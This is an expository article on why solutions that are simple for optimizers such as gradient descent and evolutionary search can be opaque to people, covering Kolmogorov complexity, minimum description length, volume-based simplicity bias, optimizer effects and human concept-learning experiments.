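# Why solutions that are simple for an optimizer can be opaque to people

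## What does it mean to call a solution simple?

An optimizer is a procedure that searches for a solution that scores well on a given measure. The best known are gradient descent, which trains the neural networks behind current AI systems, and evolutionary search, which engineers have used to design circuits and computer programs. Both tend to find solutions that are simple in some sense, yet people who examine those solutions often cannot tell how they work. Whether these two facts conflict depends on the meaning of "simple", which has several precise but incompatible definitions.

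### Two ways to search

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula made of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the total through a fixed curve and sends the result to the units after it. Gradient descent starts with random weights and a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of training examples. It uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η · ∂loss/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. In practice, each step estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent.

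Evolutionary search works on a population of candidate designs, each encoded as a string of symbols that might specify which component connects to which or which instruction comes next. A program scores every candidate, discards the poor ones and replaces them with altered copies of the good ones. Some symbols change at random, and two parents may swap parts of their strings. The program then scores the new population and repeats the process. Since the method needs only a score and no slopes, it suits things that do not change smoothly, such as the wiring of a circuit.

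In both methods, the score usually depends only on what a candidate outputs, and several candidates usually tie for the best score. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the textbook case: for any n points on a graph, a polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them exactly, but it usually predicts new points badly. Yes-or-no functions have the same problem. Seven switches have 128 settings, so if the training examples cover 100 of them, 2²⁸ functions (about 268 million) agree with every example and differ only on the other 28. Large networks also have enough capacity to memorize their training sets. Why they still do well on new data is a central open question, according to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

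The choice among solutions that fit the data can matter a good deal. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of photographs of water birds and land birds. A classifier can look at the bird or at whether there is water behind it. When bird type and background nearly always match, both rules score well, and they give different answers only for exceptions, such as a duck on a lawn.

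When several solutions score equally well, something other than the score must determine which one an optimizer finds. The optimizer's implicit simplicity measure is the ranking of solutions from simple to complex that best predicts which one it will find. Simplicity bias is the tendency to find solutions that are simple by some stated measure. Researchers have documented such a bias in neural networks many times, but whether a solution counts as simple depends on the measure chosen.

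### Counting bits

The most general way to measure simplicity is to count the bits needed to specify a thing in a given language, which is called its description length. Grünwald compares sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop can print it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it, so the best available program just contains the whole sequence and prints it.

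Kolmogorov complexity is a formal measure of how simple an object is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops, where all programs are written in one fixed general-purpose language. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice people use upper bounds or more limited languages in which they can find the shortest description.

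For learning from data the usual tool is the minimum description length principle, MDL. Its simplest version is a two-part code, which picks the model with the smallest total of

L(model) + L(data given model).

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the model, and the second is the number needed to specify the data to someone who already has the model. If the model gives probabilities, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an even chance takes one bit, a one-in-eight chance takes three, and a near certainty takes almost none. A straight line through scattered points takes few bits to specify, but the data then takes many because every miss needs correcting. A polynomial that hits every point needs few bits for the data but many for the model. MDL usually selects a model between these two extremes.

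The answer also depends on the amount of data, which is the main point of Marty and colleagues' analysis. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule "look for water" takes 100 bits to state and uses an extra half a bit per photograph, while "look at the bird" takes 1,100 bits to state and uses an extra tenth of a bit per photograph. The second rule takes 1,000 more bits to state but uses 0.4 fewer bits per photograph, so it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 2,500 photographs. With fewer photographs, the shortest description of the data relies on the background.

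An experiment by Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, shows how far apart two solutions that fit the same data can lie on this scale. The task was parity, which means saying whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Shaw and colleagues set the weights of one transformer, the type of network behind current language models, by hand with the help of a compiler. They trained another from random weights, using a close relative of the two-part code as the training objective. Both networks got every training example right, but the hand-built one took about 870 bits to encode and the trained one about 2.8 million. On test strings longer than those in training, the hand-built network stayed at 100% accuracy and the trained one fell to 60.4%. Gradient descent had missed a far shorter solution, even though Shaw and colleagues show that the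 objective favours it. They attribute this to poor optimization. This is one task and one way of counting bits, but it is reason enough to distinguish what is simple by a given measure from what an optimizer finds.

### The constant that the theory ignores

All these lengths depend on the language. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

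|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in language A. Any program in B becomes a program in A when this interpreter is put in front of it, which adds a fixed length that doesn't depend on x. The same holds in the other direction. For objects whose descriptions run to many millions of bits, a constant of a few thousand bits makes little difference.

The theorem puts no useful limit on c. Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). But a 128-bit list of outputs, one for each input, completely specifies any yes-or-no function of seven bits. A constant of a few hundred bits is therefore larger than the whole range over which such functions could differ in complexity. Less reasonable languages can disagree even more. *LT^2C^2* (2013)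 points out that for any given sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity, and *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine on which a row of zeros would count as more complex than any other string of its length. Grünwald concludes that with small data sets, details of a language's syntax may determine which hypothesis is chosen.

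The problem is smaller for large objects, but it remains. The theorem guarantees that the order of two solutions stays the same across languages only when their lengths differ by more than 2c, and the lengths of two networks with a billion weights each can easily be closer than that. The theorem also covers only general-purpose languages, which excludes single layers of neurons and circuits of fixed depth. Between languages of that kind, the gap in length can grow without limit as the inputs get longer.

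### Majority and parity

Majority and parity, for example, are closely related functions of seven bits. Majority outputs 1 when at least four of the bits are ones, and parity outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd. If the number of ones, from 0 to 7, is written as three binary digits, majority is the first digit and parity is the last.

| Language | Majority | Parity | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
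| Python expression | `sum(x) > 3` (10 characters) | `sum(x) % 2` (10 characters) | neither |
| Threshold units | 1 unit | 8 units, by the standard construction | majority |
| Two-input logic gates | 17 gates, the fewest found in one search | 6 gates | parity |

A threshold unit, an early form of the units in today's neural networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. With seven binary inputs, all weights set to 1, and a threshold of 3.5, it computes majority.

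No choice of weights makes one unit compute parity, even with two inputs. The unit must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t, where t is its threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are zero, so t > 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t > t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, where parity is 0. One unit can therefore match two-input parity on at most three of the four cases, an observation that *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) traces to Minsky and Papert. With seven bits, fixing any five leaves two-input parity or its reverse, so a single unit gets at most 96 of the 128 inputs right.

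A network can compute parity if it has a layer of hidden units between its inputs and its output. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives the usual construction. For seven inputs, it uses seven hidden units, and hidden unit k fires when at least k inputs are one. The output unit adds the hidden units with alternating signs, first minus second plus third and so on. If the input has s ones, exactly the first s hidden units fire, so the sum is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. This network has 64 weights and thresholds, compared with 8 for majority. Seven hidden units may not be the minimum, because the proof that n inputs require n hidden units, in Fung and Li's *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates* (2001), covers only n up to four and networks that connect only neighbouring layers. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural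 Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) shows that n hidden units also suffice when they are ReLU units, a common type in modern networks.

Counting logic gates reverses the order, making parity simpler than majority. A chain of six XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, computes seven-bit parity, and no function that depends on all seven bits can use fewer two-input gates. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin, 2021) used an automated search to reduce a circuit for seven-bit majority from 31 gates to 17. This did not rule out a smaller circuit, since exhaustive search becomes infeasible at around 13 gates.

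Most statements about the simplest solution report only the shortest description that anyone has found. For circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, researchers had repeatedly conjectured that majority requires substantially larger circuits than parity as the number of inputs n grows. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (Lecomte and Ramakrishnan, 2026) presents a construction, found by the AI model GPT-6 Astra, that removes the difference. With three layers, it reduces the exponent in the circuit's size from about √(n log n) to about √n, the same as for parity.

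### Function, mechanism and explanation

When people call a solution "simple", they may be referring to its function, its mechanism, or an explanation of that mechanism. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and the mechanism is how the system computes that mapping. An explanation describes how the mechanism works. The mechanism is legible if a person can state the explanation and use it to predict what the system does.

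Different mechanisms can compute the same function. *Cirbo* (Averkov, Belova and colleagues, 2024) shows two circuits that add three bits, one with five gates and the other with no XOR gates, and describes an automatic check that their outputs never differ. The description "it adds three bits" is true of both circuits, so it doesn't help an engineer predict what happens when a particular gate fails.

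A smaller mechanism can also be harder to explain. The obvious circuit for adding five bits joins two full adders, which add three bits each, to a half adder, which adds two. It has 12 gates, and anyone who knows the parts can follow it. Kulikov and colleagues' program took a few seconds to find a circuit with 11 gates, and no combination of full and half adders is that small. Part of the smaller circuit turned out to be a block that researchers had worked out years earlier, which saves gates by passing on a pair of bits p and q as p and "p differs from q". The circuit has a fairly short explanation for a reader who knows this block, so the length of an explanation depends partly on which concepts the reader already has.

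Majority has the opposite combination, a huge mechanism with a brief explanation. The circuit in Lecomte and Ramakrishnan's paper combines an enormous number of randomly chosen tests, too many for anyone to read gate by gate. Each test splits the input into k blocks, adds a fixed shift to the number of ones in each block, and checks whether the k results leave different remainders on division by k. If they do, the remainders must be 0 to k − 1 in some order. Their sum is then known, and subtracting the shifts gives the total number of ones, up to a multiple of k. Two such tests with different values of k determine the total exactly. Lecomte and Ramakrishnan rebuilt the proof from its main ideas so that people could see why it works, rather than just checking the AI's write-up and publishing it. This work was separate from finding the circuit.

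The mismatch thesis holds that an optimizer's implicit simplicity measure ranks solutions differently from the length of the shortest explanation a person can follow. It also holds that the difference is large enough that optimizers often arrive at a mechanism nobody can explain briefly when an equally good, legible one exists. A network may instead be opaque because its task involves a million unrelated facts, in which case the mismatch isn't the cause, since every good solution would be long in any language. The best tests of the thesis are therefore tasks for which somebody already has a legible solution with the same score. If optimizers regularly found that solution, or one just as easy to explain, the thesis would be wrong.

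## What do gradient descent and evolution count as simple?

Testing the mismatch thesis requires some idea of how optimizers rank solutions by simplicity in practice. For neural networks, the best-developed proposal starts with how often each function appears when the weights are random, before any training.

### Choosing weights at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function those weights compute. Many settings give the same function. If the weights are drawn at random from some distribution, the probability P(f) of getting the function f is the share of weight space that f occupies under that distribution. According to the volume argument, functions with large shares tend to be simple,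 and gradient descent tends to find them because a large region is easier to hit than a small one.

They tried this on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) functions of seven bits, and the network can express almost all of them. In the largest run they drew the weights ten billion times and counted the functions that came out. If all functions were equally likely, no function would be expected to turn up twice. In fact some turned up constantly, and the frequencies fitted Zipf's law, under which the function ranked r has probability

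P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

If the law holds for the whole ranking, the most common function accounts for more than 1% of all draws and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. This is an extrapolation, since nobody can sample the rare end. On the same assumption, about 10¹⁹ functions share half the volume, which is only about one in every 3 × 10¹⁹ functions that exist.

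Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a row and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which gives low values to rows with many repeated stretches. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical expression and with its sensitivity to changes in the input.

The constant function gives some intuition for this. The network outputs 0 for every input as long as its final sum stays below zero, and most of its roughly 2,000 weights can vary a good deal without changing that. To compute a function with no pattern, the network has to meet 128 separate conditions, each of which rules out some of the possible weight settings.

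A more general reason comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. Take any map from inputs to outputs that a short program can run. The program can go through all the inputs, work out the outputs and so find the probability P(x) of every output x. It can then give each output a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, with the likeliest outputs getting the shortest codewords. The program plus the codeword is a complete description of x, so K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant. An output that appears once in a thousand draws therefore needs only about ten bits beyond the program, which means it can't be very complex. Turned around, and applied to networks, this gives the bound

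P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

In practice, K(f) is a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

The derivation applies only to maps whose rules are short compared with their outputs, and the bound is informative only if there are many more inputs than outputs. Dingle and colleagues also tried a map built from a random 32 × 32 matrix, whose rules are not short. More than half of its inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of its outputs, but those outputs were not especially simple. The bound limits which outputs a map can favour but doesn't prove that it favours any, so researchers had to find the bias in networks by experiment.

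### Does training follow the volume?

Drawing weights at random is not training. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent picks more or less evenly from all the weights that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested a consequence of this using Bayes' rule,

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S),

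where S is the training set. P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. So among the functions that fit, the chance of finding each one should be proportional to its volume.

A good test also needs a way to change the volumes. Changing the spread of the initial weights hardly affects the bias in networks with ReLU units, but a wider spread weakens it in networks with tanh units. Mingard and colleagues compared ten-layer tanh networks with spreads of 1 and 8 on functions of seven bits. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 different sets of random initial weights. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and picking one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. The spread-1 network made far fewer errors than the spread-8 network on simple targets, but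 both did badly on very complex ones.

The spread-8 network also favours simple functions, and its simplest ones are about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. But roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. In the spread-1 network, each extra bit also roughly halves P(f), the probability of an individual function, so every level of complexity gets a similar total probability. In the spread-8 network, P(f) falls more slowly, so complex functions are more likely in total because there are more of them. In one comparison with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, the spread-1 network never produced a function with complexity much above 70, and the spread-8 network never produced one much below it.

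Mingard and colleagues then predicted the results of training without training any networks. For each level of complexity K, they multiplied the total probability of that level by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε gets all m random training examples right. They took ε from the five most accurate functions at that level. The predictions reproduced the main trends in the trained networks for three targets and several sizes of training set.

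This is good evidence that volume largely decides how complex the learned function will be, at least in a system this small, but weaker evidence about which particular function training finds. For the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread also produced more complex random functions and worse accuracy, but the full prediction could not be made. Mingard and colleagues also think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

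### Flat directions

Counting functions works when outputs are zeros and ones. But a language model outputs probabilities, which shift slightly with almost any change to a weight. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles this by measuring the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is almost as low.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε worse than the solution's. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

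V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, and the solution is at zero. If the extra loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc of area πε, where ε is the tolerance, so λ = 1. If the extra loss is w₁², the second weight can take any value and the acceptable weights form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. If it is w₁⁴, the loss is even flatter near zero and λ = ¼. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the three regions by factors of 10,000, 100 and 10.

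The next step is to weigh this room against the loss. In the Bayesian version of learning, the probability of a set of weights after n examples is proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the loss per example. Weights whose loss is more than about 1/n worse than the solution's contribute little. The region around a solution therefore has a total probability of about e^(−nL) · V(1/n), or e^(−nL) · n^(−λ) up to a constant. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy,

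nL + λ log n,

and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.12 and λ = 20. B is more probable up to about 14,000 examples, and A is more probable after that.

This is the same kind of trade-off as in MDL, and Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) made the connection exact in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. With n examples, the data usually determine each weight of a model only to within about 1/√n, so the trained model can be sent to someone using about ½ log n digits per weight, or (d/2) log n for d weights. A weight along a flat direction needs no digits, because any value works. Urdshals and colleagues prove that if some setting of the network exactly matches the true distribution of the data, there is a two-part code whose excess length, compared with a code based on that distribution,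 is λ log n plus smaller terms. In a model without flat directions λ is d/2, and in neural networks it can be much smaller.

They also checked this on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. They rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to a limited number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values, and over a long stretch of training the relationship was close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). The estimated λ rose as training continued, so gradient descent was moving toward more complex solutions with lower loss. The estimates depend on the settings of the estimation procedure and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for models of this size.

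### Short programs that take up little room

Volume in weight space is different from Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the short Python expression `s == s[::-1]` recognizes palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, at any length. A plain feed-forward network has no loops and can't reuse a comparison, so for 20 bits it has to compare the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, using separate weights for each of the ten pairs. All ten comparisons have to work, which puts many conditions on the weights, so the rule should take up little of the weight space even though its program is very short.

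Copying a number is an even simpler program. Suppose a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on odd ones. The last digit is then always 1, so a network that ignores the last input digit and always outputs 1 there makes no mistakes in training. Networks trained this way don't reliably copy even numbers.

The bound allows for cases like these because it requires complex functions to be rare but doesn't require simple ones to be common. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) shows many simple outputs with probabilities far below the bound. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, the further an output's probability is below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs aren't simple, so these outputs can't have much combined probability.

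In a network, the inputs to the map are the weights. A tidy palindrome detector would repeat one small comparison ten times, and random weights rarely contain such repetition. The hand-built parity transformer described earlier seems similarly rare among random weights, even though it took only about 870 bits to encode. So the volume measure is closer to the number of separate conditions the weights must satisfy than to the length of a program.

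### Different networks and different optimizers

The strength of the bias also depends on engineering choices, such as the activation function, the fixed curve inside each unit. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with a curve made of about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained networks with a given curve, then adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on data held back from training. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

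The new curves barely helped with classifying images. Starting from a ReLU, the search ended up near the GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When the network instead had to give the class of the same images as a single number, the new curves made it clearly more accurate, and the functions it learned were more complex. On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with the new curves matched them.

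The choice of optimizer also affects which solution training finds. Adam, the usual choice for training language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its recent slopes have been, so weights with small slopes move about as fast as those with large ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with plain gradient descent on points in a plane. One class formed a cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent found a straight line that used only the horizontal position, while Adam found a bent boundary that used both coordinates. The proofs cover a simplified Adam without momentum, but Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six datasets with misleading cues, including the water birds and land birds.

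Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, goes further in the same direction. It treats the update to a whole matrix of weights as a combination of independent directions and gives them all the same strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon in a two-layer network without activation functions. Gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern a tenth as strong takes about ten times as long. The simplified Muon learns all the patterns at once and at the same speed.

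Their results complicate the case for Adam and Muon. They added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position indicated which digit was shown. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit for longer and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When it was bright, Muon did better. A bias towards the strongest pattern helps if that pattern is the right one, so neither optimizer is safer in general.

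All these experiments use fairly small networks, so they don't show how large the differences are in a frontier language model. But they do suggest that gradient descent has no single measure of simplicity. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial data, different optimizers reached statistically indistinguishable test losses but learned different functions.

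### Does simplicity explain why networks generalize?

Much of this research set out to use simplicity to explain why networks do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a philosophical objection in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. They point out that classical learning theory has theorems about the simplicity of a whole class of models. If the class can't fit every possible dataset, a good fit to the training examples is probably not luck. Explanations of deep learning refer instead to the simplicity of the single model that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this second kind of simplicity to generalization, and that using the same word for both makes this easy to miss.

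A result that Valle Pérez and colleagues use makes the objection sharper. Let P(U) be the total volume of all functions that fit m training examples. If training picks among those functions in proportion to volume, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected error ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With 1,000 examples, P(U) = 2⁻⁵⁰ and δ = 0.01, the error is below 5%. Simplicity doesn't appear in the formula, so a network biased towards complicated functions would get the same guarantee if the functions that fit the data had the same volume. Simplicity becomes relevant only if we also assume that the patterns people want networks to learn are simple in the same way.

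Yang and colleagues offer a partial reply. They train a network on a growing part of the data and add up the bits required to encode each next batch of labels. They then subtract the bits required to encode all the labels with the final network. When the final network fits the training data almost perfectly, the difference is, on average, an upper limit on the description length of its weights, and that length in turn limits the gap between training and test error. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference had a correlation above 0.9 with that gap.

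There is a theorem about the description length of an individual trained network, but the code it uses gives short descriptions to weights that this training procedure often produces on such data. This differs quite a bit from what most people mean by simple. The objection seems right about the explanation of generalization, but it weakens the mismatch thesis less, because that thesis only needs a ranking that predicts what optimizers find.

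### Mutation and symmetric shapes

Evolution's counterpart to the parameter-function map is the genotype–phenotype map, which takes a genome to the organism or structure it produces. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle et al., 2022) explains this map's bias toward simple forms with the example of monkeys at typewriters. A monkey at a keyboard with M keys types any particular sequence of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. If a computer runs the monkey's typing as a program, the monkey can produce "01" repeated 500 times by typing a 21-character program, which has probability 1/M²¹. A genome is more like a program than a picture, so random mutations produce repetitive forms far more often than random changes to a picture would.

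One simulation evolved shapes made of square tiles. The genome specified the tiles and which sides stick together, and every shape with exactly 16 squares had the same maximum fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population. Selection can't explain this preference, since all the shapes were equally fit. A symmetric shape needs fewer kinds of sticky side, which leaves more of the genome free to vary. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) also mentions parts of the genome with no effect on the outcome as a possible source of such biases. These parts correspond to flat directions in a network.

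Timing strengthens the effect because a population tends to come across common forms long before rare ones. A common form that is good enough can then take over before a rarer, better one appears. Biologists call this the arrival of the frequent. In the simulations, how often each shape won was close to what we would expect from random genomes alone.

Natural molecules show a similar pattern. Protein complexes with six parts are much more symmetric than the full set of possible arrangements. For RNA molecules 30 units long, there are about three million possible folding patterns, but a database of natural ones contains only 17,603. Their frequencies in nature correlated with their frequencies among random sequences at 0.71. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* also finds the bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a simple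 model of development, but notes that there is far less data on how real bodies develop than on molecules.

The same reasoning suggests that when engineers evolve circuits or programs, the search is biased towards designs that their encoding makes easy to specify. If many strings decode to the same design and the decoding rules are short, simple designs should come up more often. A different encoding could favour different designs.

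### From simple functions to simple mechanisms

Almost all of this evidence is about functions and doesn't show that the mechanisms behind them are simple too. In the volume argument, P(f) adds up every setting of the weights that computes f. Most settings have no short description, so a typical network for a simple function should have weights that look largely random. The evolution experiments have the same limitation. Johnston and colleagues scored each shape by the smallest number of kinds of sticky side that could produce it, but the genome that actually evolved may use more.

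Much of this disorder may not matter, because someone studying the network can ignore a weight that lies along a flat direction or set it to zero. The local learning coefficient is defined for a particular setting of the weights, so it does provide some information about the mechanism. But it measures how precisely the weights have to be set, which doesn't determine how the network divides the computation among its parts.

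Two networks can be equally simple as measured by λ, even though one is much easier to read unit by unit. In a two-layer network without activation functions, the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A, and the second multiplies the result by a matrix B. For any rotation R, replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹ leaves the function the same. It also preserves volumes in weight space, so λ doesn't change. Before the rotation, each hidden unit might carry one meaningful quantity, but afterwards each can carry a mixture of all of them.

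ReLU units rule out most rotations, but they still allow rescaling. Multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the function unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an optimizer sensitive to such rescaling can favor one of two representations that compute the same function. The choice of optimizer can therefore affect the mechanism in ways that no measure of the function would detect.

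Dragutinović and colleagues examined the inside of their trained networks, which few of the experiments here did. Each network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, all connected through a shared layer of 64 × 64 weights. The task was always to turn each of four items into a fixed vector, but each source represented the items differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination, and both stochastic gradient descent and the simplified Muon fitted these perfectly. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent also got the other 35 right, and its shared layer used about four independent directions, which is all the task needs. The one trained with the simplified Muon failed on the unseen combinations, and its shared layer used many more directions.

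In this case a bias towards simplicity produced a simpler mechanism, with one shared solution instead of many memorized ones. But each of the four directions can be spread across all 64 units, so a person looking at the units one at a time might not notice that there are only four directions.

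## What makes a mechanism legible to people?

A mechanism is easier to follow when it divides into parts whose jobs people can name, each part does only one job, the parts affect each other only weakly, and no step requires keeping many things in mind. Some of these conditions have experimental support, while others rest mainly on argument.

### Rooms and cubicles

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of weak interaction in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has one temperature. Once temperatures have evened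 out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the entire building.

Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior, here their average temperature. This makes the system much easier to understand. A hundred cubicles form 4,950 pairs, any of which might exchange heat. If the cubicles are grouped into ten rooms of ten, there are 450 pairs within rooms and 45 pairs of rooms, so 495 relationships describe nearly all of the system's behavior.

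Parts can interact weakly without having jobs that people can name. An engineer can divide a radio into a tuner, an amplifier and a loudspeaker, each named for its job in the radio. This is a functional decomposition, a division into parts that each do a nameable job and interact mainly through those jobs. The division fails if one component does several jobs. If the same transistor helped with both tuning and amplification, replacing it to fix the tuning might also change the volume, and an explanation of either job would have to mention the other.

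Simon also argued that evolution tends to produce systems with separable parts. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the phone interrupts them. One watchmaker makes stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten blocks into a larger block, and joins ten larger blocks into a watch. The other has to put all 1,000 parts together in one uninterrupted run. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimates that the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which supports the same conclusion.

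Simon's watchmaker argument assumes that unfinished work falls apart. Gradient descent and evolutionary search usually start with a complete network or design that performs badly and then alter it, so they don't face this problem in the same form. Engineers who examined one well-known evolved circuit could not divide it into parts with distinct functions. Simon considered the possibility that the world looks hierarchical partly because people fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't.

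### Which rules people learn easily

People have their own simplicity bias. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) measured it with drawings of "amoebas" that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A logical rule determined which amoebas belonged to a species. Subjects saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory. The experiment used 41 types of rule and 215 subjects.

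Feldman measured a rule's complexity by counting how many times features appear in the shortest formula that expresses the rule using only "and", "or" and "not". Subjects made more mistakes as this number rose. They did better when fewer than half of the items fit the rule. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance, and the fit was weaker for rules with four features.

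Each rule in the best-known family picks out four objects described by three features. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins established in 1961 how hard people find each of the family's six types of rule.

| An amoeba is a member if | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is absent | 1 | 1 | easiest |
| a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | second easiest |
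| b is absent (when c is present) or a is absent (when c is absent) | 6 | 4 | middle |
| at least two features are absent | 6 | 5 | middle |
| a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | middle |
| an even number of features is present | 10 | 10 | hardest |

Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty exactly, but he found them with a factoring heuristic, and two of them are too long. The third rule can be written as "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)", which mentions features only four times. That makes it as short as the second rule, even though people find it harder. With the lengths corrected, longer rules still tend to be harder, but the match is no longer exact. One possible reason for the mismatch is that people, like Feldman's heuristic, often miss the shortest formula.

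The fourth rule is majority applied to absent features, and the last one is parity. People therefore find parity harder than majority. The same is true for threshold units, but not for logic gates, where XOR makes parity easy to compute. But anyone told to count the features and check whether the total is even could probably classify all eight amoebas correctly. The rule is hard to discover from examples but easy to apply for someone who already knows what an even number is.

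Chater's commentary, *The logic of human learning* (2000), called Feldman's result important but noted that it came from a restricted domain. Fass and Feldman later found, in *Categorization Under Complexity* (2002), that minimum description length also gave a good account of how people learn a wide range of two-dimensional categories. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, however, most theories of concept learning instead assume that people store examples without summarizing them.

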